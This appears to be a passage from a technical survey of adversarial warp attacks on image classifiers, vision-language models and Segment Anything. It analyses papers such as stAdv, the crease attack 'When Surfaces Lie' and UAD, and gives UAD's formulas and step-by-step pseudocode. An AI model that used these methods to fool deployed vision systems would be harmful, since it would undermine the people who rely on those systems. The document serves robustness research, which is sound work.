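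On ImageNet photographs, noise of up to 0.04 per pixel (about 10/255) changed GoogLeNet's answer in 90.6 per cent of cases, and adding the flow raised this to 97.8 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG19 classifier, the flow raised success from 84.3 to 89.6 per cent. Noise alone accounted for most of the success in both tests. The paper's tables include no success rate for the flow alone, although its heat maps show success rising with the flow budget.

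Two other variants try to make the warp harder to see. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) split an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and warp only the colours. People notice errors in colour detail less than errors in brightness, which image compression also relies on. Outlines stay in place while the colours shift slightly across them. This let Aydin and colleagues drop the smoothness penalty.

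On CIFAR-10, the attack by Aydin and colleagues succeeded in 98.1 per cent of cases, against 97.3 for their own version of stAdv. On larger photographs stAdv did slightly better, with 98.8 per cent against 96.1. The colour-warped images were closer to the originals by LPIPS, a neural-network distance that is lower for images that look more alike. They scored 0.009 on both datasets, against 0.021 for stAdv. Keeping every displacement below one pixel in each direction lowered the success rate to between 87 and 89 per cent. Aydin and colleagues left out images with little colour, about 15 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test set, because a colour warp barely changes a grey picture.

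*SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) restricts the flow to the most prominent object. A separate network marks this object, and the attack starts with only the pixels the network marks most strongly. If the attack fails after a set number of steps, the program enlarges the region and tries again. The attack succeeded on at least 99.86 per cent of images for each of five classifiers, with an average LPIPS of 0.0038. This is consistent with the mountain bike example, where an unrestricted attack placed most of its flow on the main object.

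### Whether people notice

To test whether stAdv images look natural, Xiao and colleagues showed people 600 warped photographs beside their originals for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The 93 participants, recruited online, gave 2,740 answers and picked the warped image 47.0 per cent of the time, with a reported margin of 1.96 points. Had they seen no difference, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, just outside that margin. Xiao and colleagues had tried weights λ from 0.0005 to 0.05 on these photographs to find the least deformation that still fooled Inception-v3, so the study tested stAdv under favourable settings. They report no success rate for this set of images.

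People who had more time were better at spotting altered images. Aydin and colleagues set no time limit and asked participants whether the second image was the same as the first or a slightly distorted version. Participants called stAdv images "the same" in 50.5 per cent of answers and colour-warped ones in 77.5 per cent. The practical ceiling is 87.0 per cent, the rate at which they called identical pairs "the same". Liu and colleagues gave more than 20 people up to 100 seconds per image and let them zoom in. They spotted the stAdv images in over 90 per cent of judgements and the colour-warped ones in about 30 per cent, but judged the salient-region warps to be unaltered 89 per cent of the time.

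The three studies don't measure the same thing. An image can look realistic and still differ visibly from the original beside it, so an attacker can pass a test of realism more easily than a side-by-side comparison. The stAdv images also differed between studies. Their average LPIPS was 0.021 in Aydin and colleagues' experiments on photographs and 0.16 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, more than seven times as high. Both teams ran stAdv as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it for invisibility.

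It seems that stAdv images look unaltered at a glance, but often not when compared closely with the original. Even when people notice the changes, the images are adversarial examples, since Liu and colleagues report that their participants could still identify the objects in them correctly.

### Newer targets

The 2018 success rates are for undefended convolutional networks of that period and are now mainly of historical interest. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, stAdv also fooled two later transformer classifiers, ViT-16 and Swin-B, on every image, though with the more visible distortion just described. *ARMOR* (2026) includes stAdv's objective, nearly unchanged, among several attacks that an automated system selects or blends against classifiers that tell real images from fake ones. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) deforms three-dimensional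 objects, represented as sets of points, instead of flat images.

An attack is harder when it has far fewer numbers to adjust. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang and colleagues optimise nine control points against eight classifiers that recognise military vehicles in radar images. Because a single gradient is too noisy to follow, the program averages the gradients from several warped copies and keeps part of the previous step's direction. The attack succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 70.6 per cent on ConvNeXt to 85.9 per cent on Swin-T. The best noise attack in the comparison averaged 74.1 per cent, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they matched the noise budget to the limits on the warp. The warps were noticeable, with an average LPIPS of 0.29, although all the noise attacks scored worse. Zhang and colleagues say that such a warp would be difficult to produce in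 a real radar signal.

### Wrinkles against vision-language models

A vision-language model processes images and text together. CLIP, a family of such models, converts both into lists of features and can classify a picture by choosing the label whose text features are closest to the image's. In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) attack vision-language models with warps that imitate creased paper or cloth.

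Their starting point is an imaginary height map z over the image, built from ripples that spread out from randomly placed centres and die away:

z(p) = Σ_k a · φ(r_k) · exp(−c · r_k)

where r_k is the distance from point p to the k-th centre, φ is a wave made of sines and cosines, a sets the height of the ripples and c how fast they fade. The map adds three sets of ripples: two to four large ones, four to six medium and six to eight small. The flow then follows the slope of the surface:

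τ₁ = γ₁ · ∂z/∂p₁,  τ₂ = γ₂ · ∂z/∂p₂

The image does not move at the crest of a wrinkle and moves most on the wrinkle's sides. If γ₁ and γ₂ are equal, the flow can squeeze and stretch the image locally but can't make it swirl.

The attack also changes the brightness, as a real crease would. It multiplies every pixel by a factor that rises with the height of the surface. At the lowest permitted settings the factor runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so the whole image loses about half its brightness. At the highest it runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Hu and colleagues never test the warp without this adjustment, so their results do not show how much of the damage comes from the warp. They call the adjustment mild and describe the attack as mainly structural.

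The attacker needs no gradients. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of eight parameter settings, scores the image that each one produces, recombines and randomly alters the best, and adds some new ones. It may score up to 350 images per photograph. The score uses a similarity measure

S = 0.3 · SSIM + 0.7 · (1 − LPIPS)

in which SSIM compares local patterns in the two images. As long as the model still answers correctly, the score is 0.7 · A + 0.3 · S, where A rises as the model's probability for the correct class falls. Once the model errs, the score becomes 1 + η · S, with η a constant between 0 and 1. Scores before an error stay between 0 and 1, so even an ugly image that fools the model beats a natural one that doesn't. Similarity is thus a preference and sets no limit on the wrinkles. In one test, a larger weight on similarity made more attacks succeed and the images look less natural,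 the opposite of what the formula would lead one to expect, and Hu and colleagues offer no explanation.

The attack lowered the classification accuracy of four CLIP models by 54, 40, 32 and 51 percentage points on 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Small ripples alone generally did more harm than medium or large ones alone, which is consistent with ADef becoming less successful as its filter widens.

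Hu and colleagues then gave the same images to models that write captions and answer questions. The table shows GPT-4's ratings of how well the captions matched the images and whether the answers were correct. The paper doesn't define "Random", but it presumably means wrinkles whose parameters haven't been optimised. "Searched" is the full attack.

| Model | Caption score, clean | Caption score, searched | Correct answers, clean | Correct answers, random | Correct answers, searched |
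|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 54.5 | 68% | 55% | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 53.2 | 64% | 47% | 40% |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 30.2 | 45% | 20% | 14% |
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5-XL) | 75.0 | 57.1 | 54% | 32% | 28% |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 56.6 | 68% | 45% | 41% |

Some captions mentioned objects that were not in the image, such as several cars in an empty street and two apples in a bedroom. The attacker had not optimised the images for captioning or question answering, so the errors carried over from one task to another. However, each captioning model was given images optimised against a CLIP model with the same type of image encoder, so the errors did not have to carry over to an unfamiliar encoder.

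The "random" column appears to show results for wrinkles that the search had not tuned. If so, untuned wrinkles account for more than half of the drop in correct answers for every model in the table, and for 25 of OpenFlamingo's 31 points, with the search contributing only the rest. These models may simply perform badly on creased and darkened pictures. It is also uncertain how natural the pictures look, since the naturalness scores came from GPT-4o and the paper reports no study with people.

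### When the warp is meant to be seen

The same optimisation also has uses beyond deception. AutoFFS, by Friedrich and colleagues, helps to plan facial feminisation surgery, which many transgender women undergo. It warps a scan of the patient's skull until classifiers trained to recognise a skull's sex give the opposite result. The surgeon can then use the warped skull as a guide to which bones to reshape and how.

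An ordinary attack would be useless here, because it would exploit some quirk of one network. Friedrich and colleagues therefore attack six classifiers at once. They want every logit for the target sex to be high, so they use a smooth version of the lowest one:

m = −T · log Σ_j exp(−l_j / T)

where l_j are the logits and T controls the smoothing. With T = 1 and logits of 5, 4 and −1, m is about −1.0, so the most resistant classifier dominates. The loss is max(0, 4.5 − m), plus penalties for uneven and bent flows. In stAdv the optimiser may stop as soon as the target draws level. Here it continues until m reaches 4.5, a point at which each classifier assigns the target sex a probability of about 99 per cent. The program also scores a mirror image of every warped skull, which keeps the two sides of the face similar, and it holds the back of the head fixed.

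Friedrich and colleagues had 444 magnetic resonance scans and kept about 15 per cent of them for testing. When the program attacked six classifiers at once, two further classifiers that took no part in the optimisation assigned the target sex to every warped test skull. When it attacked only the single best classifier, they did so for about 71 per cent of the skulls. Attacking several models at once evidently finds changes that also work on other models, although the two test classifiers came from the same families of networks as the six.

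The warps changed the chin, brow ridges, forehead and cheekbones most, where anthropologists also find differences between the sexes. Eleven people judged the sex of real skulls correctly 81 per cent of the time and saw the intended sex in 63 per cent of the warped ones. The warped skulls are poor adversarial examples by the usual definition, because human judgement often changed along with the classifiers'. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the spline and the penalties, the optimisation produced a noise-like pattern instead of a plausible skull.

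## How can a warp serve as a target in feature space?

Lu and colleagues' attack, Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation (UAD), uses a warped copy of the picture only as a target for faint noise. The warp can be drastic but not arbitrary, because noise of at most 8/255 can imitate some warped images much better than others. Most of the method deals with finding a warp that greatly changes the picture's shapes but that such noise can still imitate.

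### Any prompt and any model

The noise has to spoil the mask whatever prompt a stranger uses and whichever segmentation model they run. Written as a formula, the attacker looks for the noise r, with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε, that minimises

average over models and prompts P of IoU( M(I, P), M(I + r, P) )

where M(I, P) is the mask that a model returns for image I and prompt P. The attacker can't compute this average, because they don't know which models and prompts strangers will use. Lu and colleagues therefore build the noise on one model, SAM-B, the smallest of the three versions of SAM with 91 million parameters. They rely on transfer to the larger SAM-L and SAM-H and to other promptable models.

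The obvious approach is to attack the mask for one prompt. *Attack-SAM* (2023) did this by lowering the model's response inside the mask until the mask disappeared. Optimising the noise for several clicks at once removed more masks for unseen prompts. Lu and colleagues tried the approach on a photograph of a black dog, using four prompts: a click on the body, a click on the paw, a box, and the words "the black dog". Noise optimised for a click or a box looked like scattered specks and had little effect against the text prompt, while noise optimised for the words followed the main features of the image and had little effect against a box.

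Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023) measured this overfitting in *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*. They wanted SAM to return the mask that belonged to a different image, so a higher overlap with that mask means a better attack. With noise optimised for 100 clicks, the overlap was 57.57 per cent on those clicks and 47.03 per cent on clicks the attack had not used. Optimising for more clicks narrowed the gap but lowered the overlap on the training clicks, because the best pixel changes for different clicks conflicted.

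Zheng and colleagues then ignored the decoder and matched the encoder's features to those of the other image, which raised the overlap to 75.71 per cent. Since every prompt for an image uses the same stored features, this attack needs no prompts. Lu and colleagues also attack the image encoder, and give the further reason that its role varies less across models than the roles of the prompt encoder and mask decoder.

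### Pushing features away or pulling them towards a target

An attacker targeting the encoder can push an image's features away from their original values or pull them towards those of another image. Lu and colleagues compared both approaches on the first 100 images of SA-1B, Meta's training set for SAM. The study used TAP, a published attack, for pushing and the Activation Attack for pulling, which Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues designed for classifiers (*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, 2019). Lu and colleagues generated the noise using one segmentation model, then measured the cosine similarity between clean and noisy features on that model and a second one.

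Both attacks changed the first model's features. The noise from the pushing attack barely changed the second model's features, even though the two models had similar designs and training data. The noise from the pulling attack changed the second model's features about as much as it changed the first model's.

Lu and colleagues explain this by the tasks that the models learn. A classifier's features encode categories, so a step away from "cat" usually leads towards another category, and a second classifier will respond to it. SAM doesn't sort objects into categories, so a direction that merely leads away from the original may affect a second segmentation model no more than random noise would. However, natural images occupy only a small part, often called the image manifold, of the space of all possible pixel patterns, and every such model has learned to represent that part. A change that makes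 the features more like those of another natural image should therefore affect all of them.

The geometry of feature space suggests a similar explanation. With thousands of features, there are thousands of independent directions away from a point. Without a target, the optimiser follows whichever direction the first model is most sensitive to, and that sensitivity may be a quirk of the model's parameters. A target leaves much less choice, and its direction depends on the content of an image that both models can process.

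The experiment compared two published attacks, TAP and the Activation Attack, instead of running one attack with its sign reversed, so other differences between them may have contributed to the result.

Earlier work on classifiers seems to point the other way, but it set targeted attacks a harder goal than UAD's. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that untargeted examples transferred readily between large classifiers and targeted ones rarely did, but it counted a targeted attack as transferred only if the second model gave the chosen wrong label. For UAD, any serious damage to the mask is enough. When Sabour and colleagues made images whose features imitated those of a guide image, other networks misclassified 54 per cent of them on average, usually with a label other than the guide's, and all of these errors would count as successes by UAD's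 standard.

The results of Zheng and colleagues fit this reading. The noise they made on SAM-B gave an overlap with the target's mask of 75.71 per cent on that model, but only 26.36 per cent on SAM-L and 22.78 per cent on SAM-H. Pulling features towards a target in one model can disturb a second model's features without bringing them close to the target.

Transfer also depends on the network that the attacker uses to make the noise. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) pulled features towards a target on several classifiers. The resulting noise transferred well from classifiers that were slightly robust to adversarial examples, but poorly from ordinary ones. SAM's broad training may have given its features some of the same quality, though neither paper tests this.

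*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt Lu and colleagues' claim that the guidance of a natural target is indispensable. Xia, Yang and colleagues used the public SAM to make noise that pushes an image's features away from their original values, then tested it on models that other developers had adapted from SAM. A plain attack of this kind changed the features of a medical-scan model and a shadow-detection model much less than it changed SAM's own. It was almost as effective on a model for camouflaged objects, whose photographs and task resemble SAM's, as on SAM itself. Even on the medical model, it cut the Dice score, a measure of overlap similar to IoU, from 81.9 to 40.8.

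Xia and colleagues then improved the pushing attack. They started from a noise pattern that already worked on many images, and added randomly weighted feature differences from earlier layers to the loss to make the result depend less on SAM's exact parameters. The medical model's Dice score fell to 5.2. They also made noise on SAM-B and tested it on SAM-L, where the plain attack left a mean IoU of 24.1 per cent and the improved one 9.3 per cent. Their noise budget was 10/255, slightly above UAD's. It seems that a pushing attack can transfer if the attacker avoids relying on one model's quirks, and that a natural-looking target is one convenient way to do this.

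### Building a target from the picture itself

Any photograph could serve as the target. Inkawhich and colleagues kept a small library of images, picked a wrong class at random and used the image in that class whose features were farthest from those of the original. They acknowledge that this assumes the permitted noise can bring the features close enough to such a distant target. The method worked well on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where noise limited to 0.07 (about 18/255) and made on one classifier caused errors on another for 91 per cent of images.

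UAD's budget is less than half as large. Lu and colleagues also object that a random photograph, used as a target, may not differ enough in structure from the original. They instead build the target by warping the original, which keeps its textures and many object parts recognisable but moves its outlines to the wrong places. In their tests, SAM-B's mean IoU was 51.5 per cent under this attack, against 61.1 per cent under the Activation Attack. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) later used UAD as a comparison when attacking SAM's successor, SAM 2.

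The warped image Î, the deformed target, is the one that minimises

L = L_D + λ_C · L_C + λ_F · L_F

where L_D is the deformation loss, L_C the control loss and L_F the fidelity loss, and the two λ are fixed weights. Gradient descent changes only the flow fields that produce Î. In principle any adjustable transformation would do, including a rotation or a change of scale, but a flow field allows finer changes.

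The deformation loss is the structural similarity between the target and the original, L_D = SSIM(Î, I). It is 1 when the two images are identical and falls towards 0 as their local patterns stop matching. Without this term, the best warp would be no warp, because a flow of zeros has no roughness and zero noise matches the features of an unwarped image perfectly. Lu and colleagues show an example optimised without the term, and it has almost no structural change.

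SSIM is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, a bad mask. Sliding a patch of grass by a few pixels can lower SSIM considerably without moving the outline of anything a user might select. The advantage of SSIM is that the attacker can compute it without a prompt or a segmentation model.

The control loss keeps the warp from tearing up the image's details:

L_C = λ₁ · TV(τ) + λ₂ · Σ_u ‖τ(u) − τ̄‖

Here τ is a flow field, τ̄ is its average vector, and TV is the total variation. A uniform shift makes both terms zero, so the optimisation tends to produce shifted, slightly bent pieces of the picture.

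Without the control loss, the optimiser can lower SSIM by scrambling pixels. Lu and colleagues show such a target, whose pieces no longer contain natural shapes. It differs greatly from the original but no longer resembles a natural image, and they explain that this resemblance makes the noise transfer. They support the deformation and control losses only with these example images, and give no mask scores for attacks that omit one of the two terms.

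### Several flows behind fixed masks

With a single flow field, the deformation tended to stall. Lu and colleagues report that SSIM easily reached zero, after which the optimiser had no reason to deform the image further. They therefore optimise several flow fields at once, each of which produces its own warped copy of the picture, and combine the copies through masks that they fix in advance. If each mask m_k is 1 in the region that copy k supplies and 0 elsewhere, the target is

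Î = Σ_k m_k · ( I ∘ (id + τ_k) )

The benefit of using more than one flow field is easiest to see at the border between two regions. Suppose a picture is 100 pixels high, and its left half should take its content from 20 pixels further left and its right half from 20 pixels further right. A single flow field has to jump by 40 pixels in the middle of every row, which adds 40 × 100 = 4,000 to the total variation, counting each pair of neighbours once. Every vector also lies 20 pixels from the average, which is zero. With two flow fields, each can be a uniform shift, so both penalties are zero for each field, and the masks determine which field applies to each half.

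In this example, a strip 40 pixels wide disappears from the middle of the picture. If the two halves swap shifts, the strip appears twice. A smooth warp without folds can neither remove a strip nor duplicate it. The combined target is therefore a collage of warps, and it can show an ear in two places or cut a face in half.

Because of the masks, a warped copy contributes nothing to the target outside its own region, so changes to the flow there affect neither SSIM nor the features. Only the control loss acts on the flow vectors outside the region, and it makes them more similar to those inside.

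Lu and colleagues found that a collage gave larger structural differences than a single distorted picture, partly because of the contrast between adjoining patches. The collage also weakens the claim that the target looks natural, since few photographs contain objects that stop abruptly along an invisible border. The control loss helps keep the inside of each patch looking natural but doesn't affect the joins.

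### What the noise can reach

The fidelity loss measures how close permitted noise can come to the target in feature space. With f for the image encoder and d for the feature distance, one minus cosine similarity, it is

L_F(Î) = minimum over ‖r′‖∞ ≤ ε of d( f(Î), f(I + r′) )

The fidelity loss is the feature distance from the target to the nearest image that the attacker could submit. It can rank targets differently from d( f(Î), f(I) ), the distance from the target to the original. For example, two targets might both lie at a feature distance of 0.6 from the original. If noise within the budget can reduce the distance to 0.2 for one of them but only to 0.5 for the other, their fidelity losses are 0.2 and 0.5. A third target that starts further away, at 0.8, would still be the best of the three if the noise could reduce its distance to 0.1.

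Nobody can compute the exact minimum for a large network, so UAD estimates it with a short attack. It takes a fresh copy of the original and changes its pixel values to bring its features closer to those of the current target. It does this in four steps of 2/255, which are just enough to reach the edge of the budget. Lu and colleagues call the resulting image a proxy. UAD then measures the remaining distance between the proxy's features and the target's. It repeats this attack before each of the 40 updates to the warp, because each update changes the target.

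A proxy is itself a permitted image, so its distance from the target can't be smaller than the true minimum. The estimate is therefore either correct or too high, and more steps can make it more accurate. To test whether this matters, Lu and colleagues ran the complete attack with different numbers of proxy steps and computed the final image's relative feature similarity, which is its similarity to the target minus its similarity to the original. The score was clearly lowest without proxies and rose with the number of proxy steps, though it was only slightly higher with 40 steps than with four.

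With four-step proxies, the attack computes 240 gradients, of which 160 are for the proxies, 40 for the warp and 40 for the final noise. It would compute 1,680 with 40-step proxies. An attack that targets a ready-made photograph needs only the 40 for the final noise.

The test without proxies is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues present it as evidence for the fidelity loss, but they don't make clear whether they removed the loss or replaced the proxy with the unaltered original. With zero proxy steps, their pseudocode would compute the distance from the target to the original. The test also covers only features, so it doesn't show how much the proxies improve the attack on masks.

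The choice of cosine similarity probably matters little. Zheng and colleagues tried three measures of feature distance in their own attack. On the model they used to make the noise, the overlap with the target's mask was 74.52 per cent with cosine similarity, 75.48 per cent with the Huber loss and 75.71 per cent with the mean squared error.

When all feature lists share a large common part, their cosine similarity can be close to 1 even if the rest of their features differ. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, found this problem in some widely used encoders, though they did not study SAM. For example, two images with the features (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. If the average feature list is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a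 similarity of −1. Pulfer and colleagues therefore subtract the average first, but UAD's formula does not. If SAM's features also have a large common part, the fidelity loss will be close to zero for almost any target and will influence the choice only if its weight λ_F is large.

### Structural change against reachable distance

The deformation and fidelity losses usually conflict, because a warp that rearranges the picture more tends to produce features that faint noise can't reproduce. The weight λ_F determines how much structural change the attacker gives up for a target that faint noise can match more easily.

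Suppose the attacker has two candidate targets with equal control losses. Target A has an SSIM of 0.10 and a fidelity loss of 0.7, so its shapes differ greatly from the original's, but the noise can't closely match its features. Target B has an SSIM of 0.25 and a fidelity loss of 0.3. Without the control loss, the totals are 0.10 + 0.7λ_F for A and 0.25 + 0.3λ_F for B.

| Weight λ_F | Total for A | Total for B | Preferred target |
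|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.31 | A |
| 0.375 | 0.3625 | 0.3625 | neither |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | B |

The two totals are equal at λ_F = (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.7 − 0.3) = 0.375. Below this weight the optimiser chooses A, and above it B. A difference in smoothness would move this threshold. For example, if A's weighted control loss were 0.05 higher than B's, the threshold would be 0.10/0.4 = 0.25.

The switching weight also depends on the noise budget. Suppose doubling the budget lowered the fidelity loss to 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. The weight would rise to 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, and an attacker with λ_F = 0.5 would now prefer A. A target optimised for a small budget may therefore be more conservative than a larger budget requires.

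The fidelity loss can be low either because the noise can move the original's features a long way towards the target's, or because the two sets of features were close from the start. In the second case, imitating the target achieves little. For example, if shuffling a lawn barely changes the encoder's features, a target with a shuffled lawn has both a low SSIM and a low fidelity loss, but the masks will probably stay much the same. The stage-one loss has no term to rule this out, because SSIM compares pixels and the fidelity loss is low whenever the features end up close to the target's, even if the noise barely moved them.

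### Fitting the noise

In stage two the target stays fixed, and the attacker looks for noise r within the budget that minimises

d( f(Î), f(I + r) ) − d( f(I), f(I + r) )

The first distance term moves the features towards the target, and the second moves them away from the original. Both distances are one minus a cosine similarity, so the ones cancel and the expression equals the similarity to the original minus the similarity to the target. This is the relative feature similarity with its sign reversed. The test of proxy lengths therefore used the same quantity that stage two optimises.

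The pseudocode that Lu and colleagues provide goes through these steps:

1. Set every flow field to zero, so that the target starts as an exact copy of the original.
2. Warp the original with the current flow fields and combine the copies through the masks to get the target.
3. Make the proxy by running projected gradient descent from the original, with four steps of 2/255 that bring the features closer to the target's. Keep every pixel value within 8/255 of the original and inside the valid brightness range.
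4. Add up the SSIM between target and original, the control loss, and the feature distance between target and proxy.
5. Change the flow fields slightly in the direction that lowers this total, and go back to step 2 until there have been 40 updates.
6. Warp the original one last time and fix the result as the target.
7. Starting again from the original, take 40 steps of the kind described in step 3 towards the fixed target. The difference between the result and the original is the noise.

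The combination through masks in step 2 comes from the paper's main text, since the pseudocode only applies a general deformation function. The procedure uses neither a prompt nor the mask decoder. Steps 3 and 7 run the same kind of search for different numbers of iterations. The proxy is therefore a short version of the final attack, and the optimiser adjusts the warp according to how well this short version works.

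### Where the formulas and the pseudocode disagree

The formula for the fidelity loss in the paper by Lu and colleagues very likely contains a misprint. Lu and colleagues describe the measure as cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of the two feature lists, but the formula divides by the squared lengths. For two images with the same features (3, 4), whose length is 5, cosine similarity is 25/(5 × 5) = 1 and the distance is 0. With squared lengths, the quotient is 25/(25 × 25) = 0.04, so the distance between identical features would be 0.96.

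A programmer who copied the formula literally would get a different attack. If both feature lists had a length of 100, the quotient could never exceed 1/10,000, so the fidelity loss would be almost exactly 1 for every target and would have practically no influence on the warp unless its weight were enormous. The small scale would matter less in stage two, which uses only the sign of the gradient. But the noise could lower the loss there by shrinking the features, without turning them any further towards the target.

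The pseudocode for stage two also leaves out the term that pushes the features away from the original and minimises only the distance to the target, so it can produce different noise from the paper's formula. Suppose one noise pattern gives features with a similarity of 0.60 to the target and 0.50 to the original, and a second gives 0.55 and 0.30. The first pattern scores better under the pseudocode because it is closer to the target, but the second scores better under the paper's formula because 0.55 − 0.30 is larger than 0.60 − 0.50. The first of the 40 steps is the same in both versions because the image still equals the original at that point, so the feature distance between them is at its minimum and the omitted term has a gradient of zero.

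The missing term matters most for targets whose features were close to the original's from the start. The pseudocode's objective would be met once the noise had imitated such a target. The extra term rewards moving further from the original even when the target no longer provides a useful direction. This partly brings back the method of pushing features away from the original, which transferred poorly in the comparison of TAP with the Activation Attack.

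The pseudocode also adds the three stage-one losses without the weights λ_C and λ_F. Read literally, it sets both weights to 1, which would make B the better target in the example above.

A literal reading also causes trouble at the start. When the target equals the original and the flow is zero, SSIM is at its maximum, and the feature distance and control loss are at their minimums. In exact arithmetic, every gradient would be zero and the warp would never begin. A working program needs a small disturbance to start the warp, such as a slightly random initial flow, although rounding errors may be enough. The proxy steps use only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny rounding error can change a pixel by the full 2/255.

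## How well does chasing a deformed target work against segmentation models?

UAD did more damage than the six attacks Lu and colleagues compared it with, but most masks survived it on the larger versions of SAM. A later attack did far more damage to the same images, mostly because of how it computed the noise rather than which target it used.

### The main experiment

Lu and colleagues tested UAD on the first 1,000 images of SA-1B, which come with 98,875 annotated masks. They used SAM-B to build a separate noise pattern for each image, with the default budget of 8/255, and tried the noisy images on four models. Three were versions of SAM. The fourth was FastSAM, a faster promptable model trained on only 2 per cent of SA-1B. For each annotated mask, they used five random clicks and three boxes of varying size as prompts, then compared the predicted masks with the annotation. The table shows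 the mean IoU in per cent, so lower numbers mean more damage.

| Attack | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM, with many clicks | 68.1 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 38.1 |
| TAP | 63.5 | 75.1 | 77.4 | 37.7 |
| Activation Attack | 61.1 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 32.6 |
| UAD | 51.5 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 28.8 |

The Activation Attack, which pulls features towards those of another photograph, was the best of the older methods. UAD beat it by 9.5 points on SAM-B, the model used to build the noise, and by about 4 to 5 points on the other three. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of each mean is about 1 point even if each image counts as only one observation.

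Lu and colleagues also counted the masks whose IoU fell below 50 per cent. On SAM-B, 43.9 per cent of masks fell below that level under UAD, against 32.5 per cent under the Activation Attack. On SAM-H the figures were 23.4 and 19.1 per cent, so more than three quarters of the masks still had an IoU of at least 50 per cent with the annotation. UAD pushed 20.8 per cent of masks below an IoU of 10 per cent on SAM-B and 10.2 per cent on SAM-H. The IoU on SAM-B had a standard deviation of 34 points, so some masks were ruined while others hardly changed.

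Some of the example images suggest that the model responds to the deformed target. In a picture of a marble statue, the text prompt "Marble" made FastSAM select an area of background where the deformed target showed part of the statue. Lu and colleagues made these examples with a budget of 12/255, which is 50% larger than in the main experiment.

### What the missing clean scores hide

The results include no scores for clean images. SAM doesn't always reproduce the annotated mask even without an attack, partly because clicks can be ambiguous. The counts of ruined masks therefore include some that the model would have got wrong anyway.

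The problem is worst for FastSAM. Under Attack-SAM, the weakest attack in the table, 48.4 per cent of its masks already had an IoU below 10 per cent. Lu and colleagues suggest that FastSAM's limited training made it fragile, but it may also miss many of these objects in clean images. The gap between the weakest attack and UAD is 9.3 points on FastSAM, 9.8 on SAM-H and 16.5 on SAM-B, so by this measure FastSAM is no more sensitive to the choice of attack than SAM-H.

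Going by the table, UAD lowered SAM-H's score by at most 31 points, because the clean score can't exceed 100. The drop was at least 10 points if the clean score was no lower than the score under Attack-SAM.

### Changing the source model

UAD might have little effect on SAM-H because the noise comes from a different model. Lu and colleagues repeated the attack with noise built on larger models, and with noise built on SAM-B and SAM-L together.

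| Noise built on | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-B | 51.5 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 28.8 |
| SAM-L | 61.7 | 55.4 | 69.0 | 31.3 |
| SAM-H | 61.1 | 63.9 | 63.3 | 30.6 |
| SAM-B and SAM-L | 50.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 | 27.4 |

Each attack built on a single model worked better on that model than attacks built on the others. But even the attack with full access to SAM-H left the model's mean IoU at 63.3 per cent, and 74 per cent of masks kept an IoU of at least a half. Imperfect transfer therefore explains less than 6 points of UAD's weakness on SAM-H. The rest must come from the method, the small budget or the model's resistance to this kind of noise.

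A larger source model didn't help transfer either. Noise from SAM-L damaged SAM-H no more than noise from SAM-B did, and using both models lowered SAM-H's score by only 0.6 points.

UAD failed to transfer to the Segment Everything Everywhere Model (SEEM), which also accepts several kinds of prompt. Lu and colleagues give no figures for this test. They think the attack failed because SEEM was trained on images with a category label for every region, which would give its features category information that SAM's features lack. They suggest adding a loss term that targets such features. The attack does not yet meet the goal of working on any promptable model, and the three black-box models it did affect were all trained on SA-1B.

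### Does the warp deserve the credit?

Unlike the Activation Attack, UAD takes its target from the same picture, optimises that target and, according to the paper's formula, also pushes the features away from the original. The main experiment changes all three at once, so UAD's 9.5-point lead on SAM-B could come from any of them.

Lu and colleagues do not report a control with a random warp, which would have been useful. The attacker would shift and bend patches of the picture at random, use the result as the fixed target and fit the noise exactly as UAD does. If this worked as well as UAD, the 200 gradient computations that UAD uses to find a good target would be unnecessary. Their test with different numbers of proxy steps is the closest to such a control, but it covers only features.

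*Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model* (Liu, Shen and Zhao, 2024) provides some indirect evidence. Its attack, RGA, also pulls the features towards a target and pushes them away from the original, but the target is a mosaic of random colours. To make the mosaic, RGA segments the clean picture with SAM and lays a grid over the result, with cells one tenth as wide as the picture's shorter side. It cuts every region larger than a cell into blocks and gives each block its own colour. It expands smaller regions and colours each of them too.

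RGA also changes how the attacker computes the noise. At every step, it randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the noisy picture before passing it to the encoder. It averages the gradients over several scaled copies and keeps part of the previous step's direction (momentum).

With noise built on SAM-B and the same budget of 8/255, RGA reduced the mean IoU to 26.6 per cent on SAM-B, 28.6 on SAM-L, 31.0 on SAM-H and 5.3 on FastSAM, so UAD's 28.8 per cent on FastSAM was far above the lowest score that noise could produce. On SAM-H, 67.4 per cent of masks had an IoU of 50 per cent or less, almost three times as many as under UAD.

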